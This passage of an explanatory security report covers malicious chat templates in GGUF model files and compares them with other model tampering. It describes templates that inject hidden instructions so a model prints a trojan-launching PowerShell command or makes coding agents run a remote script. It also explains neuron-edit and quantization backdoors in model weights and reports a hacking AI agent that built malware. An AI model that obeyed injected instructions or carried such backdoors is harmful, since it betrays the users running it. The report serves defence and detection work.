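It also leaves open which files should count as attacks. Rushit21's *llamafile-chat-template-poc* openly offers a GGUF file whose template adds a hidden instruction. The page describes it as a demonstration for a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report security flaws. Fogel and colleagues also uploaded altered models and later removed them. Scanners should flag such files, but counting them as attacks would overstate the number of attackers.

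### What the November scan read

The third search, mentioned earlier, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories. Düzgün published it on 27 November through Malspark, a security research project. It found five malicious repositories belonging to two accounts.

All five repositories contained GGUF files, as did only 226,310 of the 3.27 million repositories overall. The five therefore make up about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories and one in 655,000 repositories of every kind. The first figure is more informative because most of the 3.27 million repositories had no GGUF file that could hide a program at its end, although models in other formats can have malicious templates too.

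According to ThreatRoundup, Düzgün's scan parsed 572,184 chat templates statically, meaning that it examined their text without running the templates or the models. The scan is also unlikely to have read all the weights, because the GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes, which would take almost 24 days to download over a ten-gigabit connection. In the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃 explains that Malspark's tool, GGUF Radar, can check the beginning and end of a file remotely. The large scan probably worked in a similar way.

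Checking for extra data at the end of a model file is fairly simple. A program can calculate from the tensor descriptions where the weights should end, and anything after that point is suspicious because no runtime needs it. Templates are harder to check because software must decide whether a piece of text is malicious or merely unusual.

The scan may not have covered every file. Its total comes to about 2.5 templates per GGUF repository, or fewer if it includes templates from other formats, whereas the April count by Fogel and colleagues averaged ten files per repository. The scan may have counted identical templates in a repository only once, or it may have read only some of the files. If it read only some, it could have missed a repository with a clean template in one file and an altered one in another, the trick that Fogel demonstrated in 2025.

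### Mir2k's hidden program

The larger campaign came from an account called Mir2k. ThreatRoundup reports that the account created 14 repositories on one day, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. The empty ones may have been meant to attract searches later. The other two offered "uncensored" models, one based on Qwen3.5 9B and one called Inkling-2-Mini.

An uncensored model is one that someone has modified to remove its refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had more than 6,500 models with this or a similar label in July. The label makes a good lure because model providers rarely publish such versions, so people who want one usually have to rely on a repackager.

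The attack had several stages. In the first, Mir2k published model files that had ordinary templates but also contained a complete Windows program after the weights. A runtime reads only the parts of the file that the tensor descriptions point to, so it ignored the program and the models worked normally. (The loader for safetensors, the usual format for unquantized weights, rejects files with extra data after the weights.) According to Faisal, antivirus software did not flag Mir2k's files in Düzgün's tests.

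On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates with versions that added a system message in French. It instructed the model to begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, a Windows tool for typed commands. The command would copy the hidden program out of the model file and start it. About nine hours later, Mir2k replaced the templates again. The new command searched the user's folders more widely instead of looking for the model in one fixed place, presumably because many people keep their models elsewhere.

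*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian report, points out that the user had to copy the command and run it for the computer to be infected. Chatting with the model was not enough. The model only wrote text, and the template engine did nothing that a sandbox would block.

If the user ran the command, the hidden program, called ollie, gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The program could steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, record keystrokes, take screenshots and use the webcam. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets and mined cryptocurrency when nobody was using the computer. A scheduled task kept restarting the program.

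Each part of the attack was of little use without the other. An ordinary runtime would not have started the hidden program, and the command would have had nothing to extract if the file had not contained that program. Düzgün found no earlier public report of this combination, though researchers had described both hidden template instructions and malware inside model files.

Mir2k's templates were also much easier to detect than the ones Fogel and colleagues tested. They had no trigger, so the strange command was supposed to appear in every reply. This gave the attacker more chances to persuade someone to run it, but a user could notice something was wrong after a single question.

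### timdedid's instructions for agents

The second account, timdedid, targeted coding agents that could run commands. It published the same model file under three names, each describing it as an uncensored model for "cyber" work. The model was Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, although one name suggested a later version, Qwen 3.8. The files contained no hidden program.

Their template checked the user's message for a trigger. According to ThreatRoundup, the trigger was the phrase "What is", so a user could set it off with an ordinary question. The template then added text that imitated a system instruction and directed the agent to use its command tool to download a script from another website and run it without a visible window.

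In this case, the model's tool call was enough to run a command if the agent could do so without asking for approval, and no user had to copy anything. In a chat program without tools, the same instruction could at most have led the model to write something odd.

The method follows the same pattern as the agent tests by Fogel and colleagues, but their success rates do not apply to this model. The smallest model they tested had about eight billion parameters, more than four times as many as this one. A very small model may follow the instruction but fail to write a valid tool call. The malicious instruction also named a specific tool, so an agent with different tools might not have been able to carry it out.

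Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown. The instruction to download and run it secretly is strong evidence of malice, but it does not show what kind of theft or damage was intended. The attacker could also have changed the script without editing the template, as in the fake Privacy Filter repository.

### When the files appeared and disappeared

Press accounts give different dates for Mir2k's two model uploads. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行* gives 14 and 16 November. Faisal gives 22 and 24 November, and ThreatRoundup also dates the account's first repositories to 22 November. The later dates have better support. Gigazine gives the same two-day gap as Faisal, and it may have mistaken the number of repositories, 14, for a date.

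The sources place the removal between 27 and 29 November. Düzgün lists all five repositories as still online on 27 November. Faisal wrote on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them. 黃 dates the complete removal to 29 November, but if Faisal is right, it had already happened by then. Time zones could explain some of the disagreement.

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21–22 | timdedid uploads three copies of one model |
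| 22 | Mir2k creates its repositories and uploads its first model |
| 24 | Mir2k uploads its second model |
| 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates twice; Malspark scans Hugging Face |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings, with all five repositories still online |
| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five |

The removal did not affect the Ollama copy of one of timdedid's models, mentioned earlier. Faisal found that copy on 28 November with its malicious template intact. Malspark's scan counted repositories on Hugging Face, so the five do not include this copy.

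Most of the coverage adds no independent evidence. *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026), from the Taiwanese national newspaper 自由時報, attributes the findings to Malspark, as do the other press accounts. The German report on the Ollama copy includes some independent checks, but no test of the Windows program.

Hugging Face's response gives the findings some further support. Faisal reports that the company disabled the repositories for breaching its content policy. Stokel-Walker notes that this policy also covers uncensored models, so the stated reason does not confirm Düzgün's analysis of the malware. Still, the timing makes it likely that the company acted because of the report.

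A year earlier, according to Pillar Security (2025), Hugging Face had taken the same view as LM Studio, that vetting models was up to users. Removing a malicious repository is compatible with that view, because the company can ban a particular file without promising to look for others.

### Downloads and infections

By 27 November, Hugging Face had recorded 2,428 downloads of the five models. Mir2k's Qwen model accounted for 1,488, Mir2k's other model for 458, and timdedid's three copies for 482. Faisal cites a total of 2,807 from a separate check on 28 November. The extra 379 downloads came around the time of the report or later, so security researchers collecting samples may have made some of them.

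Many of Mir2k's 1,946 downloads probably came before the malicious templates. Mir2k changed the Qwen model's template about four days after the model went online, and Düzgün counted the downloads a day later. At a steady rate, about four-fifths of the model's downloads would have included the hidden program but not the command to start it. Downloads are rarely steady, and nobody has published daily figures, so the true share could be quite different.

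The early files already contained the trojan, although 黃 describes them as completely clean. People who downloaded these files would also have received the malicious template if they downloaded the model again after the change.

After someone downloaded a model with a malicious template, several other conditions had to be met for an infection to occur. For Mir2k's models, the person had to use Windows and a runtime that applied the file's template, the model had to reproduce the command correctly, and the person had to run it. For timdedid's models, an agent needed suitable tools and permission to use them, and the outside script had to be available. The number of infections is unknown.

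The number of affected users could be higher than the number of downloads, which Düzgün describes as the upper limit. A company may download a model once and copy it to many employees, and the Hugging Face count leaves out downloads of the copy on Ollama.

Some people run commands they do not understand. The fake game-cheat campaign described earlier used the same trick without a language model. According to TechRadar, its web pages told visitors to copy a command and paste it into a Windows box. People may trust a command more when it comes from a model, especially if they asked for technical help, but this has not been measured for the Mir2k models.

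### How common malicious templates are

Malspark's scan was close to a census of one site on one day, so chance matters less than it would in a small sample. The main uncertainty is what share of malicious templates the software could recognise. It found five malicious repositories, but the true number would be ten if it caught half and 100 if it caught one in twenty. Nobody has measured that share, so five is best read as a minimum.

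The five repositories also came from only two attackers, and three of the repositories contained the same file. These are too few cases to infer how many people are using this method. The result does make it unlikely that many public templates contained openly malicious commands that day, because a popular template would have been copied into many repositories, and a crude attack in it should have appeared many times.

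A count from one day is weaker evidence about the whole year. The two campaigns were online for about a week. If attackers published five such repositories every week and Hugging Face removed them a week later, a scan on any day would find about five, but the yearly total would be 260. The same scan could have found five if these two campaigns were the only ones that year, for a total of five.

The timing of this scan was also fortunate, because Mir2k changed its templates the same day. A search of templates alone would have found nothing wrong with Mir2k's models a day earlier. Checking the end of each file could have revealed the hidden program, but an attacker who planned to add only text to the template would have left no such sign. Splunk's January survey could not have detected a change planned for February.

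Short-lived campaigns are common elsewhere on the site. TechRadar reports that the people behind the game-cheat pages worked in waves and seemed to expect each batch to disappear within days. Their pages on Hugging Face outnumbered the repositories Malspark found by about 700 to one. Among the attacks that researchers have detected, fake download pages are evidently still a more common way to spread malware than altered templates.

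Attackers can also use templates without publishing a model, and scans of public repositories would miss these attacks. Akamai, an internet company, runs a honeypot, a fake Ollama server that records attacks. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes attempts to install malware on it, including a request that created a new model with code in its template.

Malicious templates that contain only ordinary-looking instructions are the most likely to be missing from the totals. Both November campaigns involved commands that downloaded or started a program, which ordinary chat templates have no reason to contain. An instruction to recommend one company's products needs no such command and may look like a legitimate instruction from an operator. Its wording alone may not reveal who wrote it or whether users know about it. The instruction to give plausible wrong answers, which Fogel and colleagues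 tested, contains no code or web address.

Conditions in a template make malicious instructions harder to detect, although someone who reads the whole template can still see the text. A static scan can find an instruction that would appear only after a trigger, whereas a test conversation without the trigger would miss it. But legitimate templates also contain many conditions, for tools, images and reasoning, so a rule that flagged all of them would produce thousands of false alarms. A narrower rule produces a shorter list that people can review, but it is more likely to miss a malicious condition that resembles an ordinary one.

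## How template edits compare with other tampering

An attacker who republishes a model can corrupt it in ways other than editing the template. Many older model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can run commands when a program opens the file. A repository can also include Python code for the loading program to run, and the weights can contain a backdoor.

| | Template edit | Pickle file | Repository code | Altered weights |
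|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A hub account and a copy of the model | A hub account | A hub account | A hub account, a copy of the model and a computer that can run or train it |
| Cost | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Less than $100 in recent tests |
| When it acts | Whenever the runtime builds a prompt | When a program loads the file | When a program loads the model | While the model writes a reply |
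| What it can reach | The model's replies and tools | Anything the user's account can reach | Anything the user's account can reach | The model's replies and tools |
| Can a reader see it? | Yes, as text | Often, with a program that extracts text | Yes, as Python source | No |
| What else it depends on | The runtime uses the template and the model complies | The loader allows code in pickles | The user allows repository code, or the loader has a flaw | The trigger appears |

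Malicious pickle files and repository code run directly on the computer, so they can do harm even if the model never produces any output. Altered weights can do harm only through the model's output. The same is true of an altered template, unless a flaw in the runtime lets templates run code.

### Pickle files

A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding Python objects, such as tables of weights. A step can call a function that runs a command, so loading an untrusted pickle without restrictions lets its author run commands on your computer.

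In March 2026, a repository on Hugging Face was presented as a Qwen2 model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that the file contained no weights and that loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets the attacker run commands with the victim's permissions.

The file was poorly disguised. The repository's configuration described a model that would need about 300 megabytes by halaali198's estimate, but the file was about 10 kilobytes and contained the command as plain text. Even so, none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it when halaali198 found it three days after the upload. Some had reported no problem and others had not finished, so the case doesn't show that all of them would have missed it.

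The repository had 108 downloads, but halaali198 identifies no victims. The publisher's name included the word "Testing", and its 12 changes in two days could fit either an experiment or an attack. The file was dangerous in either case, and halaali198 advises anyone who loaded it to treat their computer as compromised and replace their passwords and keys, since deleting the model would not be enough.

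This danger has shrunk because PyTorch, the library that usually loads such files, now limits what a pickle can do. Versions 2.6 and later block malicious pickles by default, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An up-to-date installation would probably have blocked the fake Qwen2 file.

### Code in the repository

Some models have a design that the usual loading software does not support. Their repositories include the missing Python code, and a configuration file gives its location. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether this code may run, and it is off by default.

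On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported an attack that relied on users turning the setting on. According to ThreatRoundup, a new account published a fake model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". Its Python code collected passwords and access keys from the computer's settings and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent made for hacking, had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent ran the code on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload, so the first secrets it published were its own, including an OpenAI key and a database password. Five hours later, the same account published another model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

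The first fake model also contained two malicious pickle files and a chat template that tried to escape the sandbox. The attacker used the template as another way to run code on the host, which did not require a model to follow instructions. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickles, and the sandbox in Transformers blocks the template. On a well-maintained computer, only the Python code could still run, and only if the user had allowed it.

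Python files are ordinary text, so a user can read them on the hub before loading the model. Leaving the setting off is simpler, but two flaws in 2026 showed this was not always enough. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes one in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372. If the user had installed the kernels package, a model's configuration file could run code even with the setting off. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw, which had been present for six months. In that time, people and automated systems downloaded vulnerable versions an estimated 232 million times.

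The other case involved Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, audio and video. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports that the library fetched a model in two requests but checked for unapproved code only during the first, so an attacker could get code past the check. Version 0.38.0 fixed this and two related flaws in May.

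### What safetensors protects

Safetensors, the usual format for unquantized weights, avoids the danger of pickle by storing no instructions. The file contains a header that lists each tensor's name, number format, dimensions and position, followed by the weights as raw numbers. The loader copies these numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command that would run during loading.

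That protection covers only the safetensors file. The chat template is stored outside it, so a repackager can rewrite the template without changing that file, and the runtime will run the new template as usual. Confirming that the weights are in a safe format therefore doesn't show whether the template has been changed.

Safetensors doesn't stop repository code either, because that code is also stored separately from the weights. The second model in the JFrog case had no weights, so a safe weight format would have made no difference. Safetensors can also hold a backdoored model as easily as the original, because it accepts any numbers of the right type and size.

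GGUF offers much the same protection against pickles, because its metadata contains no Python objects. People who run GGUF files in llama.cpp therefore face little risk from pickle files or Python code in a repository. Apart from flaws in llama.cpp itself, their main concerns are the template and the weights.

### Altered weights

A common way to put a backdoor in the weights is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on a rented computer. Fogel and colleagues' comparison of attacks describes training-time poisoning as expensive and says it requires access to the training process, but this description fits attacks on a provider better than attacks on open-weight models.

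Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports on a 2026 test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She needed only ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code with a flaw that would let attackers run commands on the computer running it. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

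ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes the other test, from October. The security company put a backdoor in a seven-billion-parameter model and connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the demonstration, the model stole a project's passwords and keys as soon as a trigger phrase appeared. According to slabb's blog post about the test, *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the cost was under $50.

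"Abliterated" models are uncensored models whose makers have found the part of the weights responsible for refusals and subtracted it. ProjectDiscovery calls them the most popular reason people download modified weights without checking them. They are also hard to check, because their weights are supposed to differ from the provider's. A comparison would show changes even in a harmless model, and the user would have to work out whether any of them served another purpose.

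Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, describe a method that needs even less training. The researchers, all from Microsoft, edited individual neurons, the small units that make up most of a model's layers. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, neuron *n* adds the following to the model's calculation:

`a_n(h) × w_n`

Here *w_n* is a fixed list of numbers that makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. *a_n(h)* is a single number that determines how strongly the neuron acts on this text. Some neurons are dormant, meaning their removal barely changes the model's predictions.

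The researchers rewrote a few dormant neurons in the last layer. They chose new input weights so that *a_n(h)* stayed close to zero on ordinary text and became large when the trigger was present. They set *w_n* to favour one token of the attacker's command, so each neuron supplies roughly one token, and the neurons activate in turn until the command is complete. A few tokens are enough for a command that downloads and runs a longer program.

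The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for agents, using 23 recorded agent sessions to fit the changes. The model then produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The attack succeeded less often on Qwen3.6-27B, at 51% with 23 sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400, although the paper's abstract calls that model equally vulnerable. The edited Qwen model still scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and computer tasks, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the change.

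### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Nobody can read a backdoor in a model's weights the way they can read a sentence in a template, but software can search the weights for statistical signs of one. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector that looks for unusual neurons without needing the original model. It detected 91.4% of the edited models in their test and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones.

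That false alarm rate would be a problem on a hub. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models contained such a backdoor. The detector would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 9,690 clean models, so fewer than one in a hundred warnings would be correct. The detector could still help a company that wants to examine a few models closely.

Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, also objects in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits does not show that a detector would catch an attacker who designed around it. He adds that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection rates for real use. The paper does give rates, but only for the researchers' own edited models, so they do not answer his main objection.

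An earlier Microsoft scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). The scanner gets a model to reveal memorised text, then tests fragments of it as possible triggers. It works best when a trigger always produces the same output. It may be less useful against backdoors made by editing neurons, because that method never trains the whole model on poisoned examples and so may leave little memorised text to extract.

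Comparing the weights with the originals is more dependable. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who helped develop the neuron edits, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that reliable detection requires it. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, whereas the neuron edits make large changes in a few places. As with a template, a user needs the right original, but also has to compare gigabytes of numbers and interpret the result. Microsoft has not seen attackers use neuron edits.

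### Backdoors that appear after quantization

A model can also be harmless at full precision and malicious once someone quantizes it. In 2024 and 2025, Egashira and colleagues described attacks of this kind, which exploit the rounding that makes quantized files smaller.

Suppose, for simplicity, that quantization rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-precision models turn into the same quantized one. An attacker can train a malicious model and record its rounded weights, then train the full-precision model further to behave well while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to its recorded value. Anyone who tests the published model sees the good behaviour, but quantizing it restores the malicious weights.

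Here the attacker publishes the full-precision model. The repackager, who would usually be the suspect, is honest and produces the harmful file without knowing it. The repackager's template may match the original exactly, and the quantized weights are what correct software should produce from the published weights. Testing the full-precision model would not protect the user. The user has to test the quantized file, and even that would miss a backdoor that needs a trigger.

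An attack like this requires training, and the attacker has to predict which quantization methods people will use. It mainly threatens people who use modified models from little-known publishers. A repackager who starts with a provider's genuine release would not pick up such a backdoor unless the provider had put it there or someone had tampered with the provider's files.

### Why an attacker might choose the template

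Even when it costs less than $100, altering the weights takes more work than editing a template. The attacker has to prepare examples or recorded sessions, fit the changes and check that the model still behaves normally without the trigger. But the need for expertise may not deter attackers for long. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the idea behind their neuron edits on its own in February 2026, using a model that was already a few months old.

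A template edit is easy to make but gives the attacker less control than a backdoor in the weights. The runtime may use another template, or the model may not follow the hidden instruction, as Qwen3-8B usually did not in the AgentDojo tests. A backdoor in the weights is copied along with them, so replacing the repackager's template with the provider's would remove a template backdoor but not one in the weights.

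If the model complies, an edited template can be more flexible than edited neurons. The template can describe a goal in ordinary language, and the model can work out how to achieve it with its tools. The edited neurons produce a fixed series of tokens, which an agent will carry out only if they match its command format. When Zeng and colleagues tried one of their edits in an agent format it had not been fitted to, the model produced exactly the right action 40% of the time.

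The template's main disadvantage for an attacker is that people can read it. In the tests by Fogel and colleagues, the malicious part was fewer than ten lines long, in templates that may run to hundreds, so a hurried reader could miss it. But anyone who finds those lines can see the trigger and the attacker's instruction in full. A warning about unusual neurons is much weaker evidence, because it does not show what the neurons do or whether anyone put them there on purpose.

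## Checking a template before use

A user can check a template without running the model, because the whole program is readable text. The check has five steps:

1. Read the file's metadata without loading the model.
2. Extract every template in the file.
3. Compare each template line by line with the provider's current and earlier versions.
4. Find an explanation for every difference.
5. Start the runtime with the reviewed template, supplied as a separate file.

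To check a template, the small firm from the earlier examples needs someone who can follow a simple program, but that person doesn't have to understand the weights. The check covers only the template, so it would not detect a backdoor in the weights.

### Extracting every template

The firm should read the template in the file it intends to use rather than rely on the repository page, because Pillar Security showed that the page can display a clean template while the download contains a different one. Any of the metadata programs described earlier can read it. The firm should not load the model just to see the template, because a runtime with an unfixed flaw could run malicious code from the template during loading.

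A file can contain more than one template, but the short Python program in Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* extracts only the default one. The program also converts the text one byte at a time, which works for plain English but garbles Chinese and other characters that take up several bytes. In a comparison, the garbled characters would falsely appear as changes.

It is safer to list every key that begins with `tokenizer.chat_template`, as Splunk did. The firm should repeat the extraction for each GGUF file it plans to use.

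Some characters are invisible, and others reverse the direction of nearby text, so a line of the template can look different from what the runtime reads. *Canary*, the audit described earlier, has a rule for both. A text editor that marks unusual characters gives a human reader similar protection.

### Comparing it with the provider's versions

The provider's current template is usually in the original repository, and its history contains the earlier versions. If the template is in the tokenizer's configuration file, the firm has to turn the escape codes back into line breaks before comparing templates.

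The firm can start by comparing the repackager's template with the provider's current version, then work backwards through older ones. If the template exactly matches an older version, the repackager probably copied it from the provider and never updated it. The firm may still want the newer version, but it has no edits by the repackager to investigate.

Any program that compares text files can show whether a template has changed. Fogel and colleagues also released one for GGUF files. It extracts the default template from two files and compares their SHA-256 checksums. If the checksums differ, the program prints the added and removed lines and a similarity score. It returns 0 for identical templates, 1 for a mismatch and 2 for an error, so an automated system can block installation of a model whose template has changed.

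The similarity score measures how small a change is, which has little to do with how safe it is. The usual formula divides twice the number of matching characters by the total number of characters in both texts. Adding a 60-character sentence to a 2,500-character template gives a score of 5,000 / 5,060, or 98.8%, whatever instruction the sentence contains.

Fogel and colleagues consider this kind of comparison impractical at scale, because organisations often customise templates for good reasons and the comparison would flag every customisation. This is a serious objection for a hub with hundreds of thousands of repositories, but much less so for a firm with a few models. Once the firm has approved a customised template, it can use that version as its reference, and the next comparison will show only new changes.

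### Two harmless edits

Suppose a provider releases a template that accidentally omits the line break that followed each closing marker in training.

```
for each message in the conversation:
    write OPEN, the message's role and a line break
    write the message's content and CLOSE
if the calling program wants a reply:
    write OPEN, the word "assistant" and a line break
```

Two repackagers publish edited copies. In the comparisons below, a minus sign marks a line found only in the provider's template and a plus sign marks one found only in the copy. Anna's copy repairs the format:

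```
-     write the message's content and CLOSE
+     write the message's content, CLOSE and a line break
```

Ben's copy leaves the mistake alone and adds three lines at the top:

```
+ if the user's latest message contains "recipe":
+     write OPEN, the word "system" and a line break
+     write "Give quantities in metric units." and CLOSE
```

The firm can see what the edits do by running all three templates on the same two questions. A slash stands for a line break.

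| Template | "Why is the sky blue?" | "Suggest a pancake recipe." |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's | `OPEN user / Why is the sky blue? CLOSE OPEN assistant /` | `OPEN user / Suggest a pancake recipe. CLOSE OPEN assistant /` |
| Anna's | `OPEN user / Why is the sky blue? CLOSE / OPEN assistant /` | `OPEN user / Suggest a pancake recipe. CLOSE / OPEN assistant /` |
| Ben's | Same as the provider's | `OPEN system / Give quantities in metric units. CLOSE OPEN user / Suggest a pancake recipe. CLOSE OPEN assistant /` |

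Anna's edit adds only a line break after each message in every prompt, regardless of what anyone types. To confirm that it is a repair, the firm can check the correct format in the provider's documentation or look for the same correction in a later version of the provider's template.

Ben's edit needs much more explanation, even though it changes nothing in most conversations. It adds an instruction where the operator's instructions go, but only when the user types a certain word, which no formatting fix would require. The instruction happens to be harmless, and Ben may just prefer metric units. If the firm wants metric units too, it should delete Ben's lines and put the instruction in its own system message, where colleagues can see it.

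Real comparisons produce longer lists, but most of the differences fall into a few groups:

| Difference | Common innocent reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces, line breaks or markers | A repair | The documented format and the finished prompt |
| Code for tools, images or reasoning | A newer or older version | The provider's history |
| A default system message | The provider's or repackager's preference | Every sentence of the message |
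| A condition on words in a message | Telling a tool's result from a typed message | Everything the template adds or removes when those words appear |
| A web address, a command or a request for secrecy | Very few | The publisher's explanation, before any use of the file |

### Starting the runtime with the reviewed template

The firm should save the approved template as a text file and give it to the runtime directly, which llama-server supports with the `--chat-template-file` option. The firm can then replace the model file, for example with a smaller quantized version, without accepting the new file's template.

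The firm should still confirm that the server is using the right text. With llama-server, it can send test conversations to `/apply-template` and compare the results with the prompts it expects. One of these conversations should include tools. Because of problems like the one with Gemma 4, the firm should also try the model on a few ordinary tasks before giving it to staff.

### What Hugging Face's scanners look for

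When Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, four kinds of scan raised no warning. Each has a different purpose:

- **ClamAV**, an antivirus program, looks for malware. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, it checks every file each time someone changes the repository. Cisco provides the scanning, which covers all public files, including ones that are not models.
- **Picklescan** examines saved Python objects for dangerous content. JFrog describes it as an open-source scanner that Hugging Face built with Microsoft.
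- **Guardian**, from the security company Protect AI, looks for exploits in pickle files, in files for the Keras machine-learning library and in other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the product.
- **JFrog's scanner** looks for code that runs when a program loads a model. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a further stage that analyses the code to decide whether it is malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog explains that this reduces false alarms, because code inside model weights is sometimes harmless.

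All four scanners could work as intended and still miss an instruction to give wrong answers, because it is neither known malware nor code that runs during loading. Fogel and colleagues make the same point, but they overstate it by claiming that none of the scanners was designed to inspect executable metadata. JFrog lists malicious GGUF templates among the threats it covers, although only those that run Python code on the host.

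Palo Alto Networks' check has the same limit. Its sample program renders the template in a sandbox and returns "True" if the sandbox blocks something. Palo Alto Networks presents this as a way to ensure that a template is safe for later use, but that claim is too broad. Ben's three lines would pass, and so would a malicious instruction in their place. The program also returns "False" when the template fails with any other error, so even when the concern is unsafe code, "False" can mean the test did not work.

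Wang and colleagues also found that Hugging Face's scans missed their altered templates. They do not report how many templates they uploaded or which scanners had finished. The scanners' status matters because a file without a badge may still be waiting for its malware scan, or the scan may have failed.

Hugging Face does not appear to have added a template check since then. Its *Hub documentation* in July 2026 listed pages on scanning for malware, pickle files and leaked secrets, and on the Protect AI and JFrog scanners, but none on chat templates. The company removed the five repositories after the November attacks, but there is no public sign that it added a new kind of scan, though it could have done so without announcing it.

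Scanning every GGUF repository on Hugging Face is probably feasible. Splunk's scanner needed about ten seconds per repository, so a single copy could scan the 226,310 that existed in late November in about 26 days. Hugging Face already has the files and would then need to check only new and changed ones. The company's view of the problem may be a bigger obstacle. According to Fogel and colleagues, it replied in June 2025 that the behaviour they had reported concerned how the site displays templates and was not a vulnerability.

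### A language model as judge

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could recognise their altered templates. They gave each template to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked whether it contained harmful instructions. There were 40 altered templates, one for each combination of four open-weight models, the five classification tasks and the two triggers. Because GPT-4o's answers can vary, they asked about each template five times.

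| Altered template | "Malicious" verdicts out of five |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, news topics, short trigger | 4 |
| DeepSeek-7B, news topics, short trigger | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, product reviews, sentence trigger | 4 |
| Yi-34B, product reviews, sentence trigger | 2 |
| DeepSeek-7B, product reviews, sentence trigger | 1 |
| Each of the other 35 | 0 |

GPT-4o gave the right verdict in 15 of 200 answers (7.5%). A user who took the majority of the five answers for each template would have caught three of the 40 templates. GPT-4o never flagged a clean template, but the test included clean templates for only four models, so this is weak evidence about false alarms.

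The researchers suggest that the judge, GPT-4o, detected labels such as "World" and "Health care" because these words are rare in ordinary templates. That cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-4o flagged none of the templates for Llama-3.1-70B, even though they used the same labels and Meta's two Llama models share a conversation format. Its verdicts seem to have depended partly on chance or on small details.

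The judge's task was also difficult because an instruction to label any text containing two particular letters as positive is strange but does not look harmful in itself. Asking the judge whether each difference from the provider's template has a formatting purpose might work much better, as might using a newer model, but Wang and colleagues tested neither.

### Scanning for suspicious patterns

A pattern-based scanner checks a template's structure. Fogel and colleagues propose searching for three features together: a loop over the messages, a condition that checks the user's message for particular text, and code that adds text to the system message depending on the result. Ordinary templates often have one of these features. The combination is more suspicious if the added text claims special authority, includes a network address, or tells the model to keep something secret.

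According to the researchers, a scanner with these rules would have flagged both of the poisoned files in their evaluation. They already knew what those files contained, so this is not a measured detection rate. They also write that static code analysis cannot detect template backdoors. The two statements are compatible if the scanner is used to choose templates for a person to read, because software can find a condition and the text that depends on it but cannot reliably determine why someone added them.

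Ben's template has all three structural features, so a broad rule would flag it. A rule that also required suspicious wording would let it through, along with any harmful instruction in equally plain language. A broad rule might also flag Qwen-3's template, because that template examines the conversation to find the user's latest real message. It might flag Fogel and colleagues' safety template too, because that template edits what the user typed.

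A hub would face far fewer false alarms if it scanned each distinct template once instead of scanning every file. If a rule wrongly flagged 1% of the 1.8 million GGUF files that Fogel and colleagues counted, people would have to review 18,000 warnings. Wrongly flagging 1% of the 3,130 distinct templates would produce only about 31, so the hub could use a fairly broad rule.

A search for conditions also misses instructions that are always present. Neither Mir2k's templates nor the ones Wang and colleagues tested checked the user's message. To catch these instructions, a scanner has to examine all the text that templates add, including thousands of ordinary default system messages. Attackers who know a scanner's rules can also write templates to avoid them, so a clean result doesn't prove that a template is safe.

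### GGUF Radar

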